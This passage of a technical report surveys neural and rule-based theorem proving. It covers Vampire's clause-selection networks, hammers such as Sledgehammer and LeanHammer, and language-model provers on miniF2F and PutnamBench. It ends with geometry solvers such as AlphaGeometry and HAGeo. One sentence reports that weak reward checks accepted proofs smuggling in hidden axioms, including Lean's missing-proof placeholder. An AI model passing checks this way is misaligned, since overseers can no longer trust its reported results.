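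CSR217+1, a common-sense reasoning problem in TPTP, shows how badly a network's ranking can fail. With the TPTP network, Vampire found a proof in about 160 picks, and no clause of the proof was much lower than 50th in the queue. When the researchers scored the same clauses with the Rocq network, the last of these proof clauses ranked about 8,000th. With that ranking, Vampire would have been very unlikely to find this proof in a run of similar length.

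Different formats may explain part of the failure. First-order provers often can't read types directly, so an exporting tool has to express "x is a number" another way. The Mizar exporter adds conditions to the formulas, while the Isabelle exporter attaches labels to the terms. The same mathematics then produces quite different graphs, which the network's first stage depends on.

The single network trained on all four sources largely overcame this weakness. It was no larger than the separate networks and took 17 days to train. It matched the dedicated network on TPTP, did 1.4% better on Isabelle, and reached 99.4% of the dedicated network's result on Mizar and 95.3% on Rocq. The researchers suspect that its first stage recognises the source and that its scoring then adapts. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the network would do on a fifth source.

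Readable strategies can be just as specialised. When the researchers tuned Vampire's ordinary options for each source, the strategies for TPTP and Mizar helped on both of those but did worse than the default on Isabelle and Rocq. The Isabelle and Rocq strategies did worse than the default on TPTP and Mizar. But a developer can read these strategies and see how they differ. The TPTP and Mizar strategies both use Twee's goal-directed transformation. The other two leave definitions in place where Vampire would normally substitute them into the formulas, and they select old clauses more often than light ones, by 4 to 1 for Rocq and 16 to 1 for Isabelle. This doesn't prove which setting causes the failure, but a developer can find out by changing one setting at a time.

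### A network in place of ordering restrictions

Chvalovský and colleagues also asked whether a network could make up for the loss of superposition's ordering restrictions, which spare a prover many inferences. They had Vampire use unordered resolution and plain paramodulation, much as provers did around 1970, and trained a network for this version. An earlier experiment by Zarathustra Goertzel with E and ENIGMA had given them the idea. The table shows the share of TPTP problems that each version solved:

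| Calculus | Without network | With network |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 40.4% | 61.3% |
| Superposition | 55.3% | 70.3% |

Compared with the unrestricted version without a network, the ordering restrictions alone add 14.9 percentage points and the network alone adds 20.9. The network can therefore more than compensate for the missing restrictions, at least on problems it has trained on. But the restrictions still add 9 points with a network, so learning hasn't made the better calculus redundant.

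Unrestricted search could in principle have an advantage, because some formulas have short proofs without the restrictions and only long ones with them. The unrestricted version with its network solved four very hard problems, three in set theory and one about ordinal numbers. No other strategy in the study could solve them for a long time, but one with ordinary superposition eventually did, so the experiment found no clear case where the shorter proofs mattered in practice.

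### Networks in a portfolio

A network improves a portfolio less than it improves a single strategy, partly because it removes some of the differences between strategies. Many readable strategies differ in how they select clauses, and Vampire ignores those settings once a network makes the selection. In the study's set of five tuned strategies, the other four added 15.7% to the problems that the best one solved. Once each had its own network, they added only 8.4%. Only the strategy that solved the fewest problems on its own added more with networks than without them, 338 new problems compared with 243. It was also the only one of the five to filter its axioms with SInE, and the network did not remove that difference.

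For a larger test, Chvalovský and colleagues ran two searches for new strategies, one with networks and one without, for 20 days on one server each:

| Clause selection | Strategies found | TPTP problems covered, of 15,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 569 | 12,720 |
| Neural | 244 | 13,195 |
| Both together | 813 | 13,247 |

The neural strategies solved 527 problems that the readable ones missed, and the readable ones solved 52 that the neural ones missed. Still, the readable strategies solved 96% of the problems solved by either kind. The 20 days don't include training the initial networks, which takes about a day and a half for one strategy on TPTP, so the neural side had more computing time.

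The network makes a much larger difference when time is short. With about twelve seconds per problem, a schedule built from readable strategies solved 67.8% of the problems, and one that could use both kinds solved 76.1%. A single tuned strategy with a network solved 72.7% within the same limit, so it beat the whole schedule of readable strategies. (All these networks had trained on TPTP.)

The combined schedule took much longer to reach its final lead of 4.1%, needing 3.7 trillion instructions per problem, or roughly half an hour on one core. The readable schedule needed 4.7 trillion to reach its limit. On these problems, the network mostly speeds up proofs, and adds a smaller number that the readable strategies didn't find.

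### The 2026 competition

The version of Vampire entered in CASC-J13, 5.0.1, included several networks trained on TPTP. The 2026 competition, held in Lisbon on July 27, had 23 systems. Vampire won all four divisions (first-order theorems, false first-order conjectures, pure equations and higher-order theorems), according to FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026), a notice from the Vienna research group that helps develop the prover. TU Wien Informatics adds that it won "by a wide margin".

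Neither announcement gives scores, so they don't show how far Vampire 5.0.1 was ahead of Vampire 5.0, which had no neural networks. Vampire 5.0 ran unranked on the same problems in three of the divisions. In the division for false conjectures, the organisers used Vampire 4.8 instead.

The victory is poor evidence that the networks helped, because Vampire had also won every division the year before without them. In the 2025 first-order division, Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of 500 problems according to TPTP, 88 more than its closest ranked rival. A somewhat worse version could still have won. Even a perfect network could have raised that score by no more than 10%, because only 45 problems remained.

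A comparison with Vampire 5.0 on the same problems wouldn't isolate the networks' effect either. The system descriptions in Sutcliffe's proceedings list other changes from the same year, including better support for higher-order logic and more detailed proof output, which can affect how many solutions the judges accept. The networks may have contributed little or nothing to the win in higher-order logic, because a log on TPTP's website shows a separate program, vampire-ho, for that logic. To measure the networks' effect, the developers would have to remove them from Vampire 5.0.1, build the best schedule they can without them and run both versions on the same problems.

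Network-guided strategies got most of the processor time in at least one Vampire run. TPTP's log of that run, on a first-order problem, lists the strategies Vampire started and the number of instructions each could use. Of the first 33 strategies, 25 selected clauses by readable rules and eight used a network, but the eight had 98% of the total instruction budget. Vampire began with three network-guided strategies that could each run for about 47 seconds. Alongside them, it tried strategies with readable rules one after another, many for less than a twentieth of a second.

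Vampire 5.0.1 as a whole therefore no longer meets the definition of a transparent reasoner, although most of the strategies in this log still would on their own.

The 20-day experiment gives a rough idea of how much the networks may have added. In the log, Vampire had seven cores and 180 seconds per problem, and each core ran about three billion instructions per second. That makes about 3.8 trillion instructions, almost exactly the number that the experiment's combined schedule needed to reach its limit. The networks' gain in Lisbon was therefore probably closer to 4.1% than to the 12.2% they added at twelve seconds. It could have been larger because CASC leaves out the easiest problems, which both versions would solve, or smaller on problems new to the library, which the networks hadn't trained on.

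## Hammers and language models in proof assistants, 2020 to 2026

A hammer translates a goal from a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Rocq, into a format that automated provers like Vampire can read. It does this on demand, sends the goal to the provers, and rebuilds any proof they find in the proof assistant. Nearly all of its search follows readable rules. Since 2020, researchers have also applied language models to the same goals and to much harder ones.

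### How a hammer works

*Thor* (2022) uses a proof that √2 is irrational to illustrate Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer and the first of its kind. The user writes only an outline: suppose √2 = m/n in lowest terms, then m² = 2n², so 2 divides m², so 2 divides m, and so on to a contradiction. After each line the user calls Sledgehammer. For the line "2 divides m", it works as follows:

1. It selects a few hundred facts from a library that may hold 100,000. With luck, they include "a prime that divides a power of x divides x".
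2. It translates these facts and the goal into formulas for an outside prover.
3. It runs provers such as E and Vampire on the formulas for some seconds.
4. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer keeps only the facts that the proof used. It passes them to a tactic such as metis, a small prover inside Isabelle whose steps all go through the kernel.

The kernel checks only the rebuilt proof, so a bug in the outside prover or the translation can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. Rebuilding is usually quick. *Lean-SMT* (2025) describes a Lean tactic that rebuilds proofs from the solver cvc5, and rebuilding took less than a second for 98% of the test problems.

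The first step relies most heavily on heuristics. MePo, a hand-written filter in Sledgehammer, begins by marking the symbols in the goal as relevant. It then gives each fact in the library the score

score = W / (W + n)

where W is the total weight of the fact's relevant symbols (rare ones weigh more) and n is the number of its other symbols. Facts that score above a pass mark p get in, and their symbols become relevant too. For the next round the pass mark rises to p + (1 − p)/c. With p = 0.6 and c = 2.4, the first three marks are 0.60, 0.77 and 0.86, so each round is stricter and the selection doesn't swallow the whole library. Anyone can work out why MePo chose a fact. According to *HybridProver* (2025), Sledgehammer combines a traditional filter with machine learning.

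### Aesop, grind and the arithmetic tactics

Lean had no general hammer until 2025, but it has several tactics that search by rules. One of these, Aesop, keeps a tree of open goals and a list of rules for transforming them. Some rules are always safe, such as splitting "A and B" into two goals. Each of the others has a percentage, a rough estimate of how often the rule helps. Aesop multiplies the percentages along each branch and works on the branch with the highest product. A goal reached through two 50% rules (25%) therefore comes before one reached through a single 20% rule.

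The newer tactic grind borrows its methods from SMT solvers, which combine SAT solving with procedures for arithmetic and other theories. It assumes the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. It groups terms that must be equal, so from a = b it derives f(a) = f(b). When a term matches the pattern of a lemma, grind applies the lemma to it. It can also split the problem into cases, and it has built-in solvers for arithmetic.

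Proofs of competition problems rely heavily on two other tactics, linarith and nlinarith. The linarith tactic searches for a combination of known inequalities that adds up to a contradiction, and nlinarith does the same after multiplying facts together. To prove 2xy ≤ x² + y², for example, a user can supply the hint (x − y)² ≥ 0. This expands to x² − 2xy + y² ≥ 0, and the remaining problem is linear if the tactic treats x², xy and y² as unrelated quantities. For harder inequalities, most of the difficulty can lie in finding the right hint.

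### How many library theorems hammers can prove

Developers usually test a hammer by deleting the proofs from a standard library and counting how many it can replace. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formal verification, gives rates of 44.5% for Rocq's standard library, 40% for the proof assistant HOL Light and up to 70% for Isabelle. It warns that these rates don't reflect work in progress, where people keep reformulating their goals. In a finished library, someone has already found the right lemmas and put them in a helpful order. When a hammer fails, the user also gets no explanation of why.

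Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, built LeanHammer, the first general hammer for Lean. It starts with Aesop, which can send goals to the outside prover Zipperposition. Duper, a superposition prover inside Lean, then rebuilds the proof. The team tested LeanHammer on 500 theorems that they had held out from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The table shows the share it proved with premises from different sources, counting a theorem if any of four variants of the tool succeeded:

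| Source of premises | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| ReProver (neural) | 22.3% |
| MePo (hand-written rules) | 27.5% |
| LeanPremise (neural) | 33.3% |
| LeanPremise and MePo, results pooled | 37.6% |
| The human proof | 43.0% |

LeanHammer is a fully transparent reasoner when it uses MePo, a rule-based premise selector. The team's own selector, LeanPremise, is a neural network with 82 million weights. It turns the goal and every available premise into lists of numbers and picks the premises whose lists are most similar to the goal's. LeanHammer proved 21% more theorems with LeanPremise than with MePo. But ReProver, a neural selector with 218 million weights, did worse than MePo, probably in part because its developers designed it to find premises for the next tactic and not for the whole proof.

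Even when given exactly the premises used in the human proof, LeanHammer failed on 57% of the theorems. Some goals use features of Lean's logic that don't translate well, and others need induction or arithmetic that none of the component provers supports. Better premise selection, learned or not, can't fix these failures.

LeanPremise generalized better to unfamiliar material than Vampire's clause-selection networks did. On theorems from six Lean projects outside Mathlib, LeanHammer proved 20.7% with premises selected by LeanPremise, 14.9% with no premises, and 26.1% with the premises used in the human proof.

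### How a language model searches for a proof

At every point in a proof, the proof assistant displays the open goals and the available assumptions. A step-by-step prover passes this text to a language model, which proposes several tactics, each with a probability. The proof assistant runs them, and those that work lead to new states, which form a tree. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, use a typical version, best-first search. It always continues from the unexplored state with the highest score:

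score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities that the model gave to the k tactics leading to that state. Suppose the model gives tactic A a probability of 0.6 and tactic B 0.3, so the prover explores A first. If the best continuation after A has a probability of 0.4, the probability of that branch falls to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the prover turns to B. Every extra tactic lowers the score, so the search favours short proofs.

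This is much like a first-order prover picking its lightest clause. The selection rule is readable, but nobody can tell from the model's weights why A got 60%.

In other provers, the model writes a whole proof at once. Many recent systems work as agents that outline a proof, try to prove the lemmas separately, and use the error messages to revise.

### Training on proofs that the kernel accepts

Developers usually begin training with proofs that people have written. They replay each proof and record the state before every step, so a five-step proof gives five training examples. But human proofs are scarce. The verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, one of the largest projects of its kind, contains only about 20,000 theorems and lemmas.

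The prover can produce more training data itself. It attempts many statements, the kernel accepts some of the proofs, and the developers train the model on those before the next round. Suda used a similar loop to train Vampire's network. In reinforcement learning, an accepted proof typically gets a reward of 1 and a failed one gets 0. With this reward, the model learns nothing from a statement it never proves, so developers need many statements that are only slightly too hard for it.

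The check behind the reward must also be strict. *From Solvers to Research* describes audits of a weaker test that only compiled the file and scanned its text. That test accepted proofs with hidden axioms, including the one Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing proof. A kernel-level check caught some of the proofs that weaker filters had accepted.

### GPT-f, AlphaProof and NanoProof

In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI introduced GPT-f, which established the approach of combining a transformer (the kind of network behind modern language models) with best-first search. It wrote proofs for Metamath, a minimal system in which every small step is explicit. The maintainers of Metamath's main library accepted 23 of its proofs, which were shorter than the existing ones.

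Results from later versions of GPT-f suggest that language models gain a lot from rule-based tactics. GPT-f solved 1.6% of the problems in the miniF2F benchmark in Metamath and 29.2% in Lean, where one call to the linarith tactic can replace a long series of elementary steps. The two versions also had different training data, so tactics may not explain the whole gap.

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, relied much more on reinforcement learning. It trained on a huge collection of problems that a language model translated into Lean, and for very hard problems it also trained on variations of each one. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof worked on the algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal.

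AlphaProof needed enormous computing power, and outsiders can't rebuild it. Kripner and Straka (2026) released the data, training code and weights of NanoProof, a small Lean prover that also searches step by step. It solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 attempts per problem, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. Anyone can change one part of NanoProof, retrain it and measure the effect. But open weights don't make its search readable, so in this report's sense it is no more transparent than AlphaProof.

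### The miniF2F record

The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems. The table shows the scores developers reported on it. Scores up to January 2025 come from Papers with Code 2's *Automated Theorem Proving on miniF2F-test*, an unofficial list that links to the original papers. Later scores come from *From Solvers to Research*.

| Date | System | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Lean's tidy | Rules | 18.0% |
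| August 2021 | GPT-f in Lean | Language model | 29.2% |
| May 2022 | Sledgehammer | Mostly rules | 10.4% |
| May 2022 | Thor | Language model and Sledgehammer | 29.9% |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | Language model | 41.0% |
| October 2022 | Sledgehammer with added heuristics | Mostly rules | 20.9% |
| October 2022 | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | Language model and Sledgehammer | 38.9% |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Language model | 63.5% |
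| January 2025 | ProofAug | Language model and Sledgehammer | 66.0% |
| April 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | Language model | 80.7% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Language model | 88.9% |
| July 2025 | Delta-Prover | Language model | 95.9% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | Language model | 99.6% |
| September 2025 | HILBERT | Two language models | 99.2% |

Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, has the highest score in the survey, which corresponds to 243 of the 244 problems.

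The three rule-based baselines are old, and none includes the newer grind. The tidy tactic tries a fixed list of other tactics, and the "added heuristics" are a list of common Isabelle tactics. Zhu and colleagues tested LeanHammer on Mathlib and other Lean projects, but not on miniF2F. The best rule-based tools of 2026 would probably beat 20.9%, though it is hard to say by how much, and they would need almost five times that rate to match Seed-Prover.

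### Why olympiad problems suit hammers badly

*PutnamBench* (2024) collects problems from the Putnam, a famously hard competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. It reports that Sledgehammer proved three of the 640 problems in Isabelle, and CoqHammer proved none in Rocq. All three of the problems Sledgehammer proved concern magmas, which are sets with a single operation. Like the Robbins problem, these problems consist of short axioms about one kind of object.

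Most of the other problems involve real numbers, sums, polynomials or sequences. A first-order prover has no built-in knowledge of these, so it needs a large number of axioms about them, and proofs by induction are beyond most hammers. Many problems also require a construction. One of the easiest, from 1988, asks for a proof that every product ab of two whole numbers greater than 1 can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive. The choice x = a − 1, y = b − 1, z = 1 works, since

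(a − 1)(b − 1) + (a − 1) + (b − 1) + 1 = ab.

OpenAI's GPT-4o found these values, and Lean's arithmetic tactics completed the proof. A superposition prover could in principle find them by unification, but it would have to search a vast number of expressions built from a, b, + and ·.

Low scores on olympiad problems are weak evidence about readable search in general, because competition setters avoid problems that routine calculation can solve, and few of their problems fit the narrow forms that Twee or a SAT solver excels at. But the low scores do show that existing hammers can't cover a large part of ordinary undergraduate mathematics.

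### PutnamBench and lean-eval

Language models also did badly on PutnamBench at first. In July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its creators, told other Lean users that all the methods the team had tried solved only one of the 640 Lean problems. The Lean version later grew to 672 problems. A January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) ranks Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover first, with 668 problems solved, and lists Seed-Prover 1.5 with 581. AlphaProof solved 56.1%, according to Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, an unofficial list. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph had solved all 672 by August 25, 2026.

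High scores on miniF2F were a poor guide to performance on PutnamBench, a harder set. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 92.6% of miniF2F with 1,024 attempts per problem, but only 86 PutnamBench problems, or 13%, with 184 attempts. HILBERT, in which a general language model breaks each problem into parts for a specialised prover, solved 462 PutnamBench problems with an average of 1,840 attempts.

With both benchmarks nearly solved, Lean now hosts lean-eval, a set of much harder theorems. Most already have a published proof in ordinary mathematical language, and the task is to write one that Lean accepts. In June 2026, Seed Prover led the lean-eval leaderboard with 45 problems solved. By September, Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, led with 264, and the leaderboard still showed that total on November 23. Its solutions include proofs of Milnor's theorem that exotic seven-dimensional spheres exist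 and of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had proved only in 2025.

As at CASC, the choice of problems depends on what existing systems can do. The organiser usually dropped a problem if Aristotle, another AI prover, could solve it with one query. This puts Aristotle at a disadvantage in the ranking and removes the easier problems that a hammer would have been most likely to solve.

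### Unequal computing budgets

Budgets differ far more here than at CASC. LeanHammer's full version took an average of 6.6 seconds per Mathlib theorem on one processor core. Aleph averaged 6 hours and 9 minutes per Putnam problem, over 3,000 times as long, at an average cost of $73.98. It called Lean up to 37,061 times for its hardest problem, and its most expensive one cost $1,468.74. The Putnam problems were much harder, but nobody gives hammers this kind of budget on them.

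More money clearly helped Aleph. In January 2026, it solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. More attempts helped an older prover much less. Wischermann, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *ProofCompass*, report that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved 51.6% of miniF2F with 128 attempts per problem and 54.9% with 3,200. When a general language model suggested proof ideas and lemmas, the same prover reached 55.3% with 128. (This count leaves out the cost of running the second model.)

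A hammer would also solve more problems with more time, but probably not many more. First-order provers tend to find a proof early or not at all, and extra hours don't help when the proof needs induction or a construction the prover lacks. The difference in budgets therefore exaggerates the language models' lead, but probably doesn't explain most of it.

### Familiar problems and faulty statements

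A language model may have been trained on solutions to old competition problems. *PutnamBench* publishes no formal proofs, and its website argues that this rules out direct contamination. But informal solutions to Putnam problems are widely available, and translating a known solution into Lean is easier than solving the problem.

The Putnam exam of December 6, 2025 was a cleaner test because the problems were new. AxiomProver solved all twelve in Lean, eight of them within the exam time, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes an open-source agent that also solved all twelve, with internet search off. It took between 30 minutes and 34 hours per problem, and about 65 hours in total. Memorised solutions therefore can't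 explain most of the progress since 2024.

Small changes to familiar problems still cause failures, however. *Pythagoras-Prover* tested four strong provers on miniF2F and on a version with altered problems. All four solved 83.2% of the originals, but they failed some altered problems after solving the original versions. The altered set also had roughly twice as many problems that some provers solved and others did not.

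Faulty translations can also distort benchmark results. If the formal statement is false, no sound prover can prove it, and if it is accidentally too weak, a trivial proof may count as a success. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of miniF2F's problems. *From Solvers to Research* cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks and their offshoots that confirmed 398 faults by machine, including theorems with counterexamples and theorems that were vacuously true.

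Aleph corrected 28 PutnamBench statements during its run, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. It could do this because it also had the original problems in English. A hammer receives only the formal statement, so it cannot detect when that statement differs from the original problem.

### What hammers still add to a language model

The best direct evidence comes from Thor, which lets a language model choose between writing a proof step itself and calling Sledgehammer. On PISA, a benchmark of theorems from Isabelle's public archive, the language model proved 39% on its own and 57% with Sledgehammer. Thor also proved 8.2% of the problems that neither could prove alone. The language model found useful intermediate steps, and Sledgehammer found the premises needed to fill the small gaps between them.

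Draft, Sketch, and Prove extended this approach. A language model wrote an informal proof and turned it into an Isabelle outline, and Sledgehammer filled the gaps. This solved 38.9% of miniF2F, compared with 20.9% for Sledgehammer with added heuristics but no outline.

In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a simpler language for such outlines and improved Sledgehammer. Their system proved 69.1% of PISA with one attempt per theorem and 79.2% with eight. Baldur, an earlier system, proved 65.7% with 64 attempts. Because IsaMini used both the new language and the improved hammer, these results don't show how much each contributed.

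Rule-based tools can also correct a model's mistakes during the search. When Isabelle rejects a tactic in He and colleagues' system for seL4, the system uses a set of rules to try the same premises with other tactics or replace the premises with similar ones. Two counterexample finders, Nitpick and QuickCheck, discard false goals. If the search fails, the system runs Sledgehammer on what remains. With language models of at most about 7 billion weights, the system proved up to 77.6% of the test theorems, more than Sledgehammer alone. An earlier system that also used fine-tuned language models had proved 88 of 1,077, or 8%.

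The strongest evidence for hammers thus comes from fairly weak language models. Most leading provers since 2025 work in Lean, where hammers arrived late, and they reached nearly perfect scores on miniF2F and PutnamBench without the kind of support that Sledgehammer gives in Isabelle. They do still rely on Lean's rule-based tactics. A sample proof in *ProofCompass* shows that

9/(x + y + z) ≤ 2/(x + y) + 2/(y + z) + 2/(z + x)

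for positive x, y and z. The language model clears the fractions and supplies three squares as hints, and nlinarith completes the proof.

More capable models seem to need less hand-built structure around them. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Fuse, a workspace for formalising mathematics that the team built in early 2026 with a fixed sequence of writing, reviewing and proving. They removed much of this structure as models improved. In the last two weeks of their project on the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, one researcher worked outside Fuse and finished the remaining proof by directing two Claude models. The team didn't measure the effect of most of these changes, so this is only one group's experience.

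Language models have also become cheap enough to use on routine lemmas. Asher and colleagues gave seven models 52 lemmas from university-level mathematics, with one attempt and up to 30 minutes for each lemma. Each model solved between 45 and 52. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 47 at about four cents per solved lemma, including the cost of its failures. These lemmas aren't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' Mathlib theorems, but they are the kind of small task people built hammers to handle. On such tasks, a hammer's main remaining advantages are that it finishes within seconds and runs on an ordinary processor.

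## Olympiad geometry with and without neural networks, 2024 to 2026

Hammers solve few olympiad problems, but geometry has had specialised provers since the 1950s. In January 2024 AlphaGeometry, which combines such a prover with a language model, seemed much stronger than the purely rule-based ones. Less than two years later HAGeo, which uses written heuristics and no neural network, solved more of the same problems than AlphaGeometry had. The best learned systems still do slightly better than HAGeo on these problems.

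### Wu's method

In 1978 the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a method that turns geometry theorems into questions about polynomials. Every point gets coordinates, every assumption becomes an equation, and the method checks whether the equation for the conclusion follows. Take the theorem that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half. Put the corners at

A = (0, 0), B = (p, 0), C = (p + q, r), D = (q, r)

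and let the diagonals AC and BD meet at E = (x, y). Since E lies on both diagonals,

1. r·x − (p + q)·y = 0
2. r·(x − p) − (q − p)·y = 0

Subtracting line 2 from line 1 leaves p·(r − 2y) = 0, so y = r/2 unless p is zero. Putting this into line 1 gives r·(2x − p − q) = 0, so x = (p + q)/2 unless r is zero. These are the coordinates of the midpoint of both diagonals.

Wu's method does this systematically. It rearranges the assumptions so that each equation introduces one new unknown, then eliminates the unknowns from the conclusion one at a time. It also identifies the exceptions, which people usually leave unstated. Here they are p = 0 and r = 0, which flatten the parallelogram into a line segment.

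The method follows fixed steps with hardly any search, so it is about as transparent as a prover can be. But the polynomials can grow until they fill the computer's memory, and even a successful run gives a reader little idea why the theorem is true. Gröbner bases, another algebraic method, have the same drawbacks.

### Rules and angle equations

A deductive database produces proofs that look more like a person's. It applies a list of rules of the form "if X, then Y" until nothing new follows. One rule is that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angles APB and AQB are equal.

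*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) added a stronger algebraic part to such a database. This part gives every line a direction, which is its angle with a fixed axis, and treats directions that differ by 180° as the same. The angle between two lines is then the difference of their directions, so facts about angles become linear equations.

Suppose two circles meet at P and Q. A line through P meets the first circle again at A and the second at B. A line through Q meets the first circle again at C and the second at D. To prove that AC and BD are parallel, the program applies the circle rule twice:

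1. d(AB) − d(AC) = d(PQ) − d(CD), from the first circle
2. d(AB) − d(BD) = d(PQ) − d(CD), from the second circle

Subtracting one from the other gives d(AC) = d(BD), so AC and BD are parallel. Real problems produce many more equations, which the program solves by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations. It expresses every direction in terms of a few independent ones and checks which directions are equal. The same method works for ratios after taking logarithms, because AB/CD = EF/GH becomes the linear equation log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.

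The database and the algebra take turns, each using the other's results, until neither produces anything new. This usually takes seconds and at most a few minutes.

### Why hard problems need extra points

The rules relate only the points already in the diagram, so they can fail to prove even an easy theorem. For example, if a triangle ABC has AB = AC, Trinh and colleagues' engine can't prove that the angles at B and C are equal until D, the midpoint of BC, is added. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal those of triangle ACD, so the angles at B and C are equal.

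Choosing which point to add is hard because there are so many candidates. Ten points in general position have 45 midpoints, 630 new intersections of the lines through them, 360 feet of perpendiculars, and 90 reflections of one point in another. That makes 1,125 candidates before counting any circles. A program could add three such points in more than a billion ways.

Older programs used written templates. One of them applies when OA and OB are perpendicular and equally long, and extends the line AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. AlphaGeometry replaced the templates with a language model of 151 million weights. Few formal geometry proofs existed to train it on, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own:

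1. A program built nearly a billion random diagrams.
2. The rule engine deduced everything it could about each one.
3. For each fact, the program traced the proof back to the points it had used.
4. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the fact, the program marked it as an auxiliary point, and the model learned to supply such points.

This produced 100 million different theorems, about 9 million of which needed auxiliary points. On a new problem, the engine runs first. If it finds no proof, the model proposes points and the engine tries again with each one. AlphaGeometry keeps the 512 most promising sequences of points and continues for up to 16 rounds. Only the choice of points is opaque, since the engine makes every deduction by written rules.

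### From 10 problems to 21 without a network

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO) of 2000 to 2022, a set now called IMO-AG-30 or IMO-30. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9, which counts partial marks as fractions of a problem. They reported that Wu's method, which they called the previous state of the art, solved 10 when allowed up to 48 hours per problem.

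"Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations" also tested AlphaGeometry's rule engine without the language model, and it came closer to the full system than Wu's method did. An older deductive database solved 7 problems, and adding the new algebra doubled that to 14. Hand-written templates for adding points to the diagram raised the total to 18. The language model raised it to 25, which is 11 more than the rule engine alone and 7 more than the engine with templates. The rest of the lead over Wu's method came from improvements to the rule engine, whose steps people can read.

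Three months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) retested Wu's method in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. They translated the problems by hand for JGEX, an older geometry program, and solved 15 of the 30. Four others could not be expressed in JGEX. On an ordinary laptop, 14 of the 15 took under five seconds each and the other took three minutes. On the problems the method failed to solve, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes, so a 48-hour limit would hardly have helped.

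Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's rule engine together solved 21 problems, between the averages for bronze and silver medallists (19.3 and 22.9). Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system did not, so those two combined solved 27. Algebra and step-by-step deduction evidently fail on different problems.

### HAGeo

Duan, Liang and colleagues reported a more surprising result in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (December 2025). Their rule engine solved 15 of the 30 problems without extra points. When they added points at random and tried again, it solved 25, matching AlphaGeometry's reported score. With written heuristics for choosing the points, their system, HAGeo, solved 28.

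The heuristics use the fact that the engine already has a drawing with exact coordinates, which it needs for checks such as whether three points lie on a line. HAGeo works as follows:

1. It lists the points that have a special position in the drawing. These include points where at least three lines or circles meet, midpoints and reflections that happen to lie on another line or circle, and feet of perpendiculars that happen to lie on another line. It also includes some random constructions.
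2. It picks a candidate at random, adds it and repeats this for six rounds.
3. It runs the rule engine for up to 60 seconds.
4. If there is no proof, it starts again with other points, up to 4,096 times.

For example, in the triangle with A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), the altitudes meet at H = (1, 1), and the midpoint of BC is L = (2, 0). Reflecting H in L gives X = (3, −1). The circle through A, B and C has its centre at (2, 1), and both B and X are √5 away from it, so X lies on the circle. X is a promising point to add because it lies on the circle even though its construction doesn't use the circle. The drawing is only used to choose the point, and the engine still has to prove any fact about X that the proof uses.

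HAGeo can try so many combinations because its engine is fast. On the same machine, it averaged 1.75 seconds on the 30 problems, while AlphaGeometry's engine averaged 42.77 seconds. Duan and colleagues rewrote the slowest rules to need fewer comparisons and merged equal quantities before solving the equations. Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, HAGeo's can also handle two differently named points that turn out to be the same point.

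HAGeo meets the definition of a transparent reasoner because anyone can read its rule, which is to pick from candidate points at random. However, its success is only partly intelligible. A reader can see why each point was a candidate, but must study the finished proof to see why the chosen set worked.

### A faulty step in a readable engine

Duan and colleagues also found an error in AlphaGeometry's published proof of the first problem of 2020. Its ninth step assumes that M, N and E lie on a line, which no earlier step proves. They therefore credit AlphaGeometry with 24 problems instead of 25.

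The language model probably didn't cause the error, since it only proposes points and the rule engine makes the deductions. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake. AlphaGeometry's rules were readable, but it had no small kernel like Lean's to reject a bad step. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand, which is a weaker safeguard than a kernel but would probably catch such an error.

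### The test on 409 problems

Thirty problems are too few to distinguish between strong systems, and most of these are fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore built HAGeo-409, a set of 409 competition problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the original 30.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo | HAGeo with more attempts |
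|---|---|---|---|---|---|
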